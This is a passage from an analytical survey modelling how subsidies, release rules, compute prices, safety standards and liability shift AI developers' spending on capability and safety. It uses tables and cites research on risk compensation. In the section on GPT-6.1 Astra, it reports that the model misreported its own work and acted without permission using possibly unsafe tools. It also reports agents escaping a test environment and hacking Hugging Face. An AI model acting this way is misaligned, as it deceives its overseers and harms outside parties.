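| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 | −0.13 | 27.3% | 28.2% | 7.3 years | 1.4 years |

With five firms, the fivefold increase in resources raises each firm's safety investment almost fivefold, but the chance of doom still rises because investment in speed grows slightly faster. The changes in risk are small here, and their size depends on the simple formulas. Splitting a fixed pool of 0.3 units among more firms also raises the risk, from 22.7 per cent with two firms to 26.9 per cent with five.

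A firm that expects to lose from AGI does not gain by dropping out, since the others carry on. In the case with five firms and small budgets, a firm that put nothing into speed would expect to lose 0.19, compared with 0.09 if it raced. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, uses the same reasoning to explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing heavily. Dziuda suggests there that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and capability.

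The conclusion about the number of firms depends heavily on the model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that competition can be most reckless with two rivals and that adding more reduces the danger. Each player in that model chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the only drawback of tighter restrictions is that they make the player less competitive. The gain from slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the outcome when there are more competitors. The two models differ in the resource pool and also in what determines the danger, which in the 2025 model depends only on the least restrained player. A regulator would have to decide which model describes the industry better before using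 either to justify cutting or expanding compute.

### Rules that tie capability to safety

A release rule says that a model's capability may not exceed what the developer's safety work can support. In its simplest form, the rule is

c ≤ κs + b.

Here b is the capability the rule allows with no safety investment, and κ is the additional capability it allows per unit of safety. The feasible set under this rule is a sublattice, unlike the one under a fixed budget. The maximum of two permitted points has the capability of one of them and at least as much safety as that point, so the rule permits it. Their minimum has the safety of one of them and no more capability than that point, so the rule permits it too.

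If the developer always builds as much as the rule allows, then c = κs + b, and each extra unit of safety comes with κ more units of capability. A safety subsidy then raises both investments, even if they are substitutes in the payoff:

ds/dt = 1 / −(κ²π_cc + 2κπ_cs + π_ss), and dc/dt = κ · ds/dt.

The table shows the change in *capability* per unit of safety subsidy under each arrangement, with π_cc = π_ss = −2 and κ = 1. Safety investment rises in all nine cases.

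| | Cross-effect −1 | Cross-effect 0 | Cross-effect +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of c and s | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Fixed pool | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Binding release rule | +0.17 | +0.25 | +0.50 |

When a release rule is binding, safety work has extra value because it allows more capability. Suppose one more unit of capability would earn the developer 30 cents, and each unit of safety allows two more units of capability. Each unit of safety is then worth an extra 60 cents, so the developer will keep adding safety until the last unit would lose 60 cents without the earnings from the capability it allows.

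A stricter rule can raise safety for the same reason. With the numbers in the table, lowering b by one unit cuts capability by half a unit and raises safety by half a unit for each of the three cross-effects. The developer partly makes up for the lost allowance by doing more safety work.

The rule ties capability spending to safety spending only while the developer wants all the capability it is allowed to build. Suppose Company B, whose investments are substitutes, may spend no more than five times as much on capability as on safety. Without a subsidy, it spends 100 on capability and 20 on safety, which is right at the limit. With the 25 per cent credit, it spends 40 on safety and could spend 200 on capability, but it still wants to spend only 100, so the rule no longer binds.

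A developer can face both a release rule and a fixed compute budget. If it has 100 units of compute to divide between capability (c) and safety (s), and the release rule is c ≤ 9s + 10, the most capability it can reach is 91, with 9 units of safety. A small safety subsidy would not change this split, because more safety would take compute from capability, which the developer values more. Ten more units of compute would raise capability to 100 and safety to 10, so a public grant of compute would increase both investments.

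### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a written rule of this kind. The company says it will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. The limit on capability rises in steps instead of a straight line, so a little more safety work may not raise it until the developer reaches the next step. The permitted combinations of capability and safety still form a sublattice, as they do under any rule whose limit on capability never falls as safety rises.

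Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet tighter security requirements. It released the model in September, at first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

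Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest about what it had or had not done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and Ray (2026) quotes the company's verdict in the headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

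The cancellation is good evidence that a release standard can be binding at a leading company. OpenAI could earn nothing from customers on GPT-6.1 Astra's extra capability unless the model behaved better, so the return to capability depended on safety. Zeff also reports that OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and this fits a binding standard too.

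The case provides much less evidence about investment. OpenAI had already paid to train the model when it cancelled the release, and Zeff does not report whether the later safety work used new resources or took them from capability research. One cancelled release also doesn't give a value for κ, because the standard applied to the model's behavior in tests, not to OpenAI's safety spending. More safety spending might have fixed the problem cheaply or failed to fix it.

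Commercial motives could also explain part of the decision. Customers who hand over long tasks do not want a model that misreports its work, so OpenAI might have held this one back without any safety rule. OpenAI also has some power to waive the rule. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If leadership would relax the standard whenever a rival got too far ahead, the standard belongs in the developer's payoff, not its feasible set, and the argument from a binding rule no longer holds.

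A release rule may also leave a gap, because a developer could keep investing in a model it cannot sell and use it for its own research. OpenAI has narrowed this gap for some models. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

Over shorter periods, safety work at OpenAI has displaced capability work. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences after AI agents it had created escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company gave up development time for security, as a developer with a fixed pool of resources would. If the stronger defences later allowed it to build and release more capable models, the security work would have raised capability in the longer run.

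## When extra safety leads to more capability and no less risk

When capability and safety are complements, a subsidy on safety alone raises investment in both. Accidents then become less likely only if the added safety lowers the risk, ρ, by more than the added capability raises it.

### The condition for risk to fall

Write ρ_c for the change in risk from one more unit of capability investment, which is positive, and ρ_s for the change from one more unit of safety investment, which is negative. A small rise in the subsidy changes risk by

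dρ/dt = ρ_c · dc/dt + ρ_s · ds/dt.

For a subsidy on safety alone, the earlier formulas give dc/dt = π_cs/D and ds/dt = −π_cc/D. Risk therefore falls if and only if

|ρ_s| · |π_cc| > ρ_c · π_cs,

where the bars remove the minus signs. If c and s are substitutes, the right side is negative and the condition always holds. If they are complements, it may fail. The sceptical argument treats substitutes as the troublesome case, but for risk they are the easy one. Complementarity, which lets Topkis's theorem predict that both choices rise, is what leaves the effect on risk uncertain.

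Dividing both sides gives a more intuitive version:

π_cs / |π_cc| < |ρ_s| / ρ_c.

The left side is how much capability the developer adds for each extra unit of safety. The right side is how much it could add before risk returned to its old level. With π_cc = −2 and π_cs = 1, the developer adds half a unit, so risk falls if the right side is 0.8 and rises if it is only 0.3. The same test applies when the extra safety comes from a mandate or from outside researchers who publish their methods, because the left side depends only on how the developer adjusts c to a given s.

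If alignment work also makes a model more capable, ρ_s has to include the danger from the added capability. If that danger outweighs the protection, ρ_s is positive, and a safety subsidy could raise risk even when safety and capability are substitutes. The additive developer in the earlier example avoided this by cutting its own capability investment to match.

### One laboratory and a supply of safety work

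An economist's model, written for people who work on existential risk, shows how large the capability response can be. Outside researchers supply safety work, s, and a single laboratory then chooses c. The probability that its system causes no catastrophe is e^(−c/s). The laboratory's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and c + k otherwise, so its expected payoff is

π = e^(−c/s) · (c + k).

The constant k measures how much the laboratory prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. One more unit of c raises the prize by a proportion 1/(c + k) and lowers the survival probability by a proportion 1/s. The laboratory does best when these proportions are equal, so it chooses c = s − k, or zero if s is less than k.

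If k is 0, the laboratory sets c equal to s, and the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), about 37 per cent, however much safety work it receives. If k is 1, extra safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The last column of the table adds a ceiling on useful capability.

| Safety work (s) | Survival, k = 0 | Capability chosen, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 and c at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
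| 1 | 37% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 37% | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 37% | 15 | 39% | 83% |

If the laboratory had kept c at 1 when s rose from 2 to 4, the probability of survival would have risen to 78 per cent. The laboratory made no mistake by its own standards, since its expected payoff rose from 1.21 to 1.89. The losers are people who share the danger but gain less from the extra capability. In this model, safety work raises the probability of survival only if k is negative, which means the laboratory considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

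These results match the condition above. Each extra unit of safety leads the laboratory to add one unit of capability, but offsets the added risk from c/s units. That amount is half a unit when k is 1 and s is 2, and exactly one unit when k is 0, in which case risk does not change.

The payoff is *log-supermodular*, meaning that its logarithm is supermodular. The logarithm is ln(c + k) − c/s, and its cross-effect, 1/s², is always positive, so more safety always increases the percentage gain from more capability. With k = 0, raising c from 1 to 2 lowers the payoff by 26 per cent when s is 1 but raises it by 21 per cent when s is 2. Taking logarithms does not change which option is best, so Topkis's theorem applies and the laboratory's chosen capability cannot fall as s rises. The payoff itself is not supermodular everywhere, since with k = 0 its cross-effect turns negative once c exceeds 2s.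 Taking logarithms works here because the laboratory gets s for free. If it had to pay for s, it would subtract the cost from the payoff, and the logarithm would no longer split into these two simple terms.

### Safety as a cut in the price of capability

In economic terms, the result arises because the laboratory faces a trade-off between capability and survival, and safety work changes the rate at which it can exchange one for the other. A laboratory that insists on 61 per cent survival can have one unit of capability when s is 2 and two units when s is 4, so doubling s halves the survival it gives up per unit of capability.

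When one good becomes cheaper, a shopper may buy more or less of the other. With k = 0, the payoff is survival multiplied by capability. Economists call such preferences Cobb–Douglas, and a shopper who has them responds to a price cut by buying more of the cheaper good and the same amount of the other. With a positive k, survival and capability are closer substitutes. The laboratory then adds so much capability that its chance of survival falls, which is why it goes from one unit of capability to three instead of two.

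Other survival curves can give the same result. For example, if survival is 1 − c²/s, small amounts of capability are almost harmless. With k = 0, the best choice is c = √(s/3), and survival is two thirds at every level of s. The result depends on safety work stretching the whole curve, which allows proportionally more capability at any given level of risk. c = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is certain to be safe, so the model does not imply that all useful AI is dangerous.

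A ceiling on useful capability changes the result. In the last column of the table, the laboratory reaches the ceiling when s is 4, and any further safety work raises survival. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common and crashes more numerous. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

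Real benefits are more likely to level off gradually than to stop at a ceiling. Suppose the payoff after survival is 1 + 3(1 − e^(−c)), which starts at 1 and approaches 4. The laboratory's best choice is then c = ln(0.75(s + 1)), as long as s is above one third. As s rises past that point, survival falls from 100 per cent to a low of about 66 per cent when s is near 1.4, then climbs to 79 per cent at s = 8 and 85 per cent at s = 16. Capability keeps rising throughout, and between s = 8 and s = 16 this increase cancels about a third of the improvement in survival that the safety work would have brought if capability had stayed the same.

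Errors about risk can matter more than the amount of safety work. Suppose a laboratory believes it has done twice as much safety work as it really has. With k = 1 and s = 2, it chooses c = 3 instead of 1, and survival is 22 per cent instead of 61. Correcting the belief would make the system much safer without any new protection, whereas doubling the real safety work without correcting the belief would lower survival to 17 per cent. The economist therefore suggests reducing risk through evaluations that reveal danger, or a cap on capability, because these do not invite the same increase in capability.

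### A safety breakthrough in a competitive market

A developer with rivals has a further reason to turn safety into capability. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether AI safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. The app lets users explore a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the main results in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

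The model starts from a curve showing the safety available at each level of performance. A system that takes more risk can perform better, provided it avoids a disaster. A breakthrough lifts the curve, so companies would become safer if they kept performance constant. But each company can also use the breakthrough to offer a stronger system than its rivals at a risk it is willing to accept. When they all do this, they move along the new curve towards more performance and less safety, and can end up as unsafe as before.

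The offset stops at a *performance boundary*, where further performance is too expensive to be practical. Companies that care little about safety may already operate there, so a safety breakthrough makes them safer instead of raising their performance. Companies that hold back for safety's sake operate further from the boundary, and small improvements may not make them safer until alignment is cheap enough for them to reach it. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious. Similarly, in the economics of accidents, Hause's *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (2006) shows that stronger risk aversion makes people offset a larger share of a safety measure.

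Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety breakthrough would raise total risk in practice. In the race model, that would require both an improvement that scales to all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins. In the one-laboratory model, safety improvements always scale this way, because a higher s makes even the most capable systems proportionally safer. Its prediction that safety work backfires should therefore carry less weight.

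The performance boundary is a less reliable limit for safety work such as RLHF, because that work may also help researchers push the boundary out. Modeling Cooperation notes that the race model ignores this possibility, and expects some risk compensation in such cases, though probably less than when companies are far from the boundary. Google DeepMind aims for this kind of improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends expanding the *Pareto frontier*, the set of best available combinations of safety and performance, typically by making a safe design perform better, and adds that some designs might improve both.

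In the one-laboratory model with k = 1, s = 8 and a ceiling of 3, survival is 69 per cent. Suppose an alignment advance doubles s to 16. Survival rises to 83 per cent if the ceiling stays at 3, rises only to 78 per cent if the advance also lifts the ceiling to 4, and stays at 69 per cent if the ceiling doubles to 6. For a laboratory that remains at its ceiling, risk falls only if the advance raises safety by a larger percentage than it raises the ceiling.

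RLHF could therefore add to risk through its spillover and by making a developer comfortable releasing a stronger model than it otherwise would. Either effect can occur without the other.

### The climber and the chalk

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures can do harm even if no developer reacts to them. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

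Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
4. If an action is expected to make things worse, one should not take it.

A failure here means an event on the scale of at least 10,000 deaths. The argument is about how bad the first failure is, whereas ρ is the probability that one happens. On this view, a safety measure could therefore lower ρ every year and still do harm. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, the average wait for a failure is ten years. Halving the chance doubles the wait and, if power grows steadily, also doubles the expected power at the time of failure.

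Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. *Optimists* deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. *Holists* accept that the first failure will be worse but consider the whole course of events. A serious failure might teach people more than a mild one, the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster, or the disaster might happen anyway, so it makes sense to prevent smaller harms before it. *Mitigators* want to limit the damage of a failure, as a safety net would for the climber.

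They reply to the optimists that all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable the measures can become. Safety also requires precision, whereas almost any use of great power can cause damage. Even if AI helped to improve safety as fast as danger grew, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster. They raise similar doubts about mitigation, but accept that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she fell.

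Much depends on the first premise. A constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure certain in the long run, but a falling risk need not. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. Safety work that makes risk fall in this way is unlike chalk. Because people and devices are fallible, such a steady decline is hard to achieve, but it may not be impossible.

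The second premise also has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Above a certain height, a fall is fatal and climbing further cannot make it worse. They doubt that the harm from an AI failure has such a maximum, since AI might do things worse than killing everyone. If there is a maximum, delaying a failure once AI can cause that much harm is a benefit, because people live longer before it happens.

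They suggest, in part of their reply to the holists, that AI will attract more investment if it seems safe, and that the disaster may then come sooner. Safety and capability are complements here at the level of the whole industry. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also warns that attempts to pursue safety can sometimes make AI risks arrive sooner.

### Why the offset may be only partial

Some safety work gives a developer no reason to add capability. In the one-laboratory model with k = 1 and s = 2, suppose a new technique removes all danger from systems up to c = 0.5, and removes from any stronger system as much danger as a c = 0.5 system used to pose. Survival for stronger systems becomes e^(−(c − 0.5)/s). The laboratory still chooses c = 1, and survival rises from 61 to 78 per cent. The technique raises survival by the same proportion for all systems above c = 0.5, so it does not change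 the percentage gain from extra capability. Modeling Cooperation similarly reports that safety insights that do not scale with performance reduce risk.

Other safety measures can make people more careful. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, distinguish between technologies that reduce the harm from an accident and those that make one less likely. Seat belts reduce the harm, so they always weaken the reason to drive carefully. Better brakes make an accident less likely, but they may also strengthen the reason to pay attention, because an attentive driver can make more use of them. Rumble strips at the edge of a road make it less urgent for a tired driver to rest. Whether people take more or less care depends on whether the technology raises or lowers the marginal benefit of care, which is again a cross-effect. A tool that flags suspicious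 behavior by an AI system might lead to more human review if it makes review more productive, or to less if managers come to believe that review is unnecessary.

Hoy and Polborn also explain why a costless improvement in safety technology can leave everyone worse off. When careful drivers protect others as well as themselves, each driver who becomes less careful puts the rest at greater risk. If care benefited only the person taking it, better technology could not make that person worse off. For the same reason, a safety technique that benefits an AI developer may still harm the public.

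Greater use can offset a safety improvement, just as greater capability can. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. In its model, safer AI lowers firms' cost per unit, so they sell more. If all firms get the same improvement and fees stay fixed, the size of this effect follows from the paper's demand formula. Suppose the most any customer would pay is $1, and each unit costs 40 cents plus 10 cents for accidents. Halving the accident rate raises sales by 10 per cent, so the number of accidents falls by 45 per cent. But if accidents cost 50 cents per unit, sales are already very low. Cutting the accident rate by a fifth then doubles sales and raises the number of accidents by 60 per cent. As with early aircraft, safety work increases the number of accidents in this model only when the product is so dangerous that few people use it.

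Whether better safety techniques lead to more capability also depends on why a developer does safety work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a company that makes safety concessions to worried staff, up to a fixed limit on what it will sacrifice. Better techniques would then provide more safety for the same sacrifice, without giving the company a reason to build a stronger system. If regulators or the public demand particular measures instead, the company may adopt whatever satisfies them, and new safety techniques then affect its choices even less.

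Evidence from other fields mostly shows that riskier behavior offsets only part of the benefit of safety measures. The modern debate began in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of US car safety rules by driving more dangerously. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behavior, but much less than the direct protection from the devices. *Give PrEP a chance*, which criticizes the idea of such offsetting in HIV prevention, calls Peltzman's results erroneous. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests have found some offset, but that they used national or other aggregate data, which hide individual behavior.

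Motor racing allows a closer look, because organizers record every crash and the drivers are all highly skilled. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers in the US stock car series NASCAR became more reckless as their cars became safer. Injuries still became less likely, according to the NZ Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*. In data from 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013, a 10 per cent improvement in driver safety was associated with an increase in recklessness of at most 3.8 per cent.

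Two other racing studies are less reassuring. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk, a harm that a count of injured drivers would not include.

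Everyday precautions seem to produce smaller responses. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, people stood nearer to someone wearing a mask, but this offset at most part of the mask's protection. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* describes an analysis in which adjusting for possible risk compensation hardly changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

Racing is probably the better comparison for leading AI companies, since a little more speed can decide who wins. The comparison also depends on how much safety concerns hold the companies back. In a discussion of the one-laboratory model, one critic doubted that AI companies were meaningfully holding back. If they were already building the most capable systems they could, safety work would reduce risk without leading them to add capability. The economist agreed that restraint was weak at the time but expected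 it to grow as systems became more dangerous. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that restraint has since grown, at least for releases, which gives safety work more potential to lead to the release of stronger models.

Restraint does not have to lead to more danger, however, if developers can identify a safe level of capability. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. As safety progress raises the threshold, firms that stay exactly at it increase their capability by the same amount, and the risk remains zero.

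Faster safety progress also reduces the profit that firms give up through this restraint. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when they develop at full speed. If the threshold rises half as fast, keeping to it together leaves them better off than racing together, provided that racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5 per cent a year. If it rises 80 per cent as fast, the same is true for any risk above 2 per cent a year. The firms may still race, because each has to trust the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

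## How subsidies, standards, liability and compute prices move one developer

A subsidy on safety raises safety investment and moves capability investment in the direction of the cross-effect. Governments can also tax capability, make computing power cheaper, require a minimum level of safety, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. The earlier formulas for two smooth choices cover these policies too. Below, the developer can change c and s freely, without a fixed budget or a release rule. Unless a source is named, the calculations come from those formulas and the invented companies.

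### A tax on capability

Suppose the developer pays a tax of τ on each unit of capability investment. The tax lowers the marginal return to capability and has no direct effect on the return to safety, so

dc/dτ = π_ss / D and ds/dτ = −π_cs / D.

A tax on capability lowers capability, because π_ss is negative. It also lowers safety if the two are complements, and raises safety if they are substitutes. The tax changes safety by as much as an equal subsidy on safety changes capability, but in the opposite direction. For example, if a one-unit subsidy on safety raises capability by 1/3, a one-unit tax on capability lowers safety by 1/3.

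With substitutes, the tax must lower risk. With complements, the developer builds a weaker system but also protects it less, and risk falls only if

π_cs / |π_ss| < ρ_c / |ρ_s|.

The corresponding condition for a safety subsidy was π_cs / |π_cc| < |ρ_s| / ρ_c. At least one of the two conditions must hold at a well-behaved optimum. If both failed, multiplying the reversed inequalities would give π_cs² ≥ π_cc · π_ss, and D would not be positive. A regulator can therefore always lower risk with either a small safety subsidy or a small capability tax, but has to know which one will lower it.

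With π_cc = π_ss = −2 and π_cs = 1, whether a safety subsidy or a capability tax lowers risk depends on how much added capability one unit of safety can offset. Both lower risk if it offsets between 0.5 and 2 units. Below that range, for example at 0.3 units, the subsidy raises risk and the tax lowers it. Above it, for example at 3 units, the reverse is true.

Taxing capability while subsidising safety can lower capability and raise safety even when capability and safety are complements. With the same numbers, this happens whenever the tax rate is between half and twice the subsidy rate. The balance also matters for Company A, which chose high capability and high safety with the 25 per cent credit. If the government also charges $4 million for high capability, the company returns to its original choice of low capability and low safety. With a 35 per cent credit and the same charge, it chooses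 low capability and high safety.

In the earlier example of an additive spillover, a developer cannot avoid the tax by getting capability from RLHF instead. A 10 per cent tax makes the developer cut capability investment until the next dollar of it brings in $1.10, at which point usable capability has fallen from 100 to about 83. Any capability that extra RLHF adds replaces capability the developer would otherwise have bought. Relabelling is a more serious problem, since a developer that records ordinary product work as safety research pays no tax on it.

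### Cheaper computing power

As shown earlier, cheaper compute raises both investments when they are complements but may lower one when they are substitutes. By revealed preference, total compute use cannot fall, so if one investment falls, the other must rise by at least as much.

Suppose c and s are both measured in units of compute, with π_cc = −1, π_ss = −4 and π_cs = −1.5. A one-unit cut in the price of compute then raises capability investment by 1.43 and lowers safety investment by 0.29, so risk must rise. If returns diminish faster for capability than for safety (π_cc = −4 and π_ss = −1), the same cut lowers capability investment by 0.29 and raises safety investment by 1.43, so risk must fall. When both investments rise, the effect on risk depends on whether the added capability raises risk more than the added safety lowers it.

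The effect is also ambiguous when developers compete. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if performance scales faster than safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets can raise or lower risk, depending on the number of firms.

Free compute that a government reserves for safety experiments may increase a developer's safety work by less than the amount granted. A developer that already buys 20 units for safety and receives 10 free units can buy 10 fewer. If the price of compute stays constant, its best choices of c and s don't change. The grant changes them only if it exceeds what the developer would have used for safety anyway, or if the developer must use it in addition to the compute it already devotes to safety.

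### A minimum safety standard

A minimum safety standard affects a single developer only if it requires more safety work than the developer already does. In that case, a developer that stays in the market must do more, and capability responds to the extra safety just as it does under a subsidy. But the standard lowers the developer's profit, whereas a subsidy raises it, and a strict enough standard can drive the developer out of the market.

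Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model standards with two firms. A *generalist* builds a general-purpose AI system, and a *specialist* adapts it to one use, such as medical screening. Each can add performance, α, and safety, β, which play the parts of c and s. Every unit of performance in the finished product earns r_α and every unit of safety earns r_β. The generalist receives a share δ of this revenue, and its own work costs

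c_αα·α² + 2c_αβ·αβ + c_ββ·β².

The cross-term c_αβ is positive if working on both attributes costs more than the sum of working on each alone. The cross-effect on the generalist's payoff is −2c_αβ, so a positive cross-term makes performance and safety substitutes and a negative one makes them complements. When a legal minimum θ binds on the generalist, its best level of performance is

α = δr_α / (2c_αα) − (c_αβ / c_αα)·θ.

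The table uses c_αα = c_ββ = 1, δr_α = δr_β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5. Profit here counts only the generalist's own work.

| Cost cross-term | Performance and safety without a minimum | Performance with the minimum | Profit without | Profit with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (substitutes) | 0.18 each | 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| −0.4 (complements) | 0.42 each | 0.45 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

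When capability and safety investment are substitutes, the minimum removes most of the system's performance and nearly all of this profit. When they are complements, performance rises slightly and the minimum costs the generalist very little, partly because the generalist was already close to complying.

Laufer and colleagues also solved the full game by computer for several cross-terms. When the law regulated only the generalist, the generalist's performance fell as the cross-term rose. When the cross-term was negative, the generalist provided more safety than the law required, and both firms did so when both faced a minimum. The formula for one developer may explain this, because with the numbers in the table, a generalist whose cross-term is below −0.5 would choose more than 0.5 units of safety without any law. A regulator who saw such a developer exceed the minimum should therefore not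 attribute the extra safety to the minimum.

With a very high cross-term, the firms divided the work. If the law regulated only one of them, whether the generalist or the specialist, that firm provided the safety and left performance to the other.

### Why a weak standard can backfire with two firms

Laufer and colleagues first prove the backfiring in their paper's title for a game in which safety is the only attribute, so it does not depend on the cross-term. Suppose each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 1, and the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

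Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.49 units of safety. The generalist can stop working on safety, because the specialist will have to supply whatever is missing. The specialist adds all 0.49 units and still makes a profit of about 0.005, so it stays in the market. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the product is less safe than it was without the law. A minimum of 0.38 has the same effect and lowers safety by about a quarter.

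The proof covers any division of revenue that gives each firm something. Backfiring also occurred in simulations of almost 50,000 games that included performance, all with a zero cross-term. Backfiring happens because two firms share the work, and a single developer has no other firm to leave it to. Regulating both firms can solve the problem. In the same example, a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each firm's profit to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

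Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also has an AI provider and firms that build on its model, but minimum standards do not backfire there. Since safety training lowers the cost of each unit sold, safety and output are complements. The firm's unit cost is

a + b / N^η,

where N is the amount of safety data behind its product, including a discounted amount for the provider's data. The constant a is the cost that remains with perfect training, b is the cost of avoidable accidents when N is 1, and η is how quickly data reduces them. If data costs λ per unit, the firm wants N to reach

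K = (ηbA / λ)^(1/(1+η)).

A is the profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and it grows with the size of the market. With η = 1, quadrupling the market doubles the amount of safety data the firm wants.

If the provider supplies less data, the firms buy more until they reach K again. A minimum below K therefore changes nothing. A minimum above K makes the firms raise N to the required level, and Tsoy proves that the provider then invests at least as much as before. Auditing the provider directly does not lower N either.

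Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to that model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit downstream competition and bargaining. With quadratic costs, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount of safety when there is no regulation, whatever the generalist has done. Regulation makes the specialist fill any gap in safety, which gives the generalist a reason to leave one. The firms in Tsoy's model already fill the gap without regulation. They also negotiate the provider's fee after it has invested in safety, so a provider that invests less in safety earns less.

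Neither result guarantees that a real standard will work. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and a very strict standard may lead firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. Because the provider in Tsoy's analysis does not choose capability, complementarity between safety and output does not show that investments in safety and capability are complements.

### Liability for harm

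*Strict liability* makes a developer pay for harm it causes however careful it was, while *negligence* makes it pay only if it took too little care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says US developers are almost certainly already liable for at least some harms, but leaves the details to courts and legislatures.

If a strictly liable developer pays damages of L after an accident, its expected payoff is

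π(c, s) − L·ρ(c, s).

Because capability makes accidents more likely and safety work prevents them, a rise in L lowers the return to capability and raises the return to safety. If the two investments are substitutes, these responses reinforce each other, since lower capability makes safety work more rewarding and more safety makes capability less rewarding. If they are complements, lower capability weakens the reason for safety work, and more safety strengthens the reason to add capability. Capability investment can then rise, or safety investment can fall, despite the direct effect of L.

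The table uses the earlier formulas with π_cc = π_ss = −2 and a cross-effect of +1 for complements and −1 for substitutes. All of these values are measured with liability included. The last four columns give the change in investment per unit of liability.

| Danger added by a unit of c | Danger removed by a unit of s | Complements: c | Complements: s | Substitutes: c | Substitutes: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
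| 1 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.33 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.33 | +1.67 | −1.67 | +2.33 |
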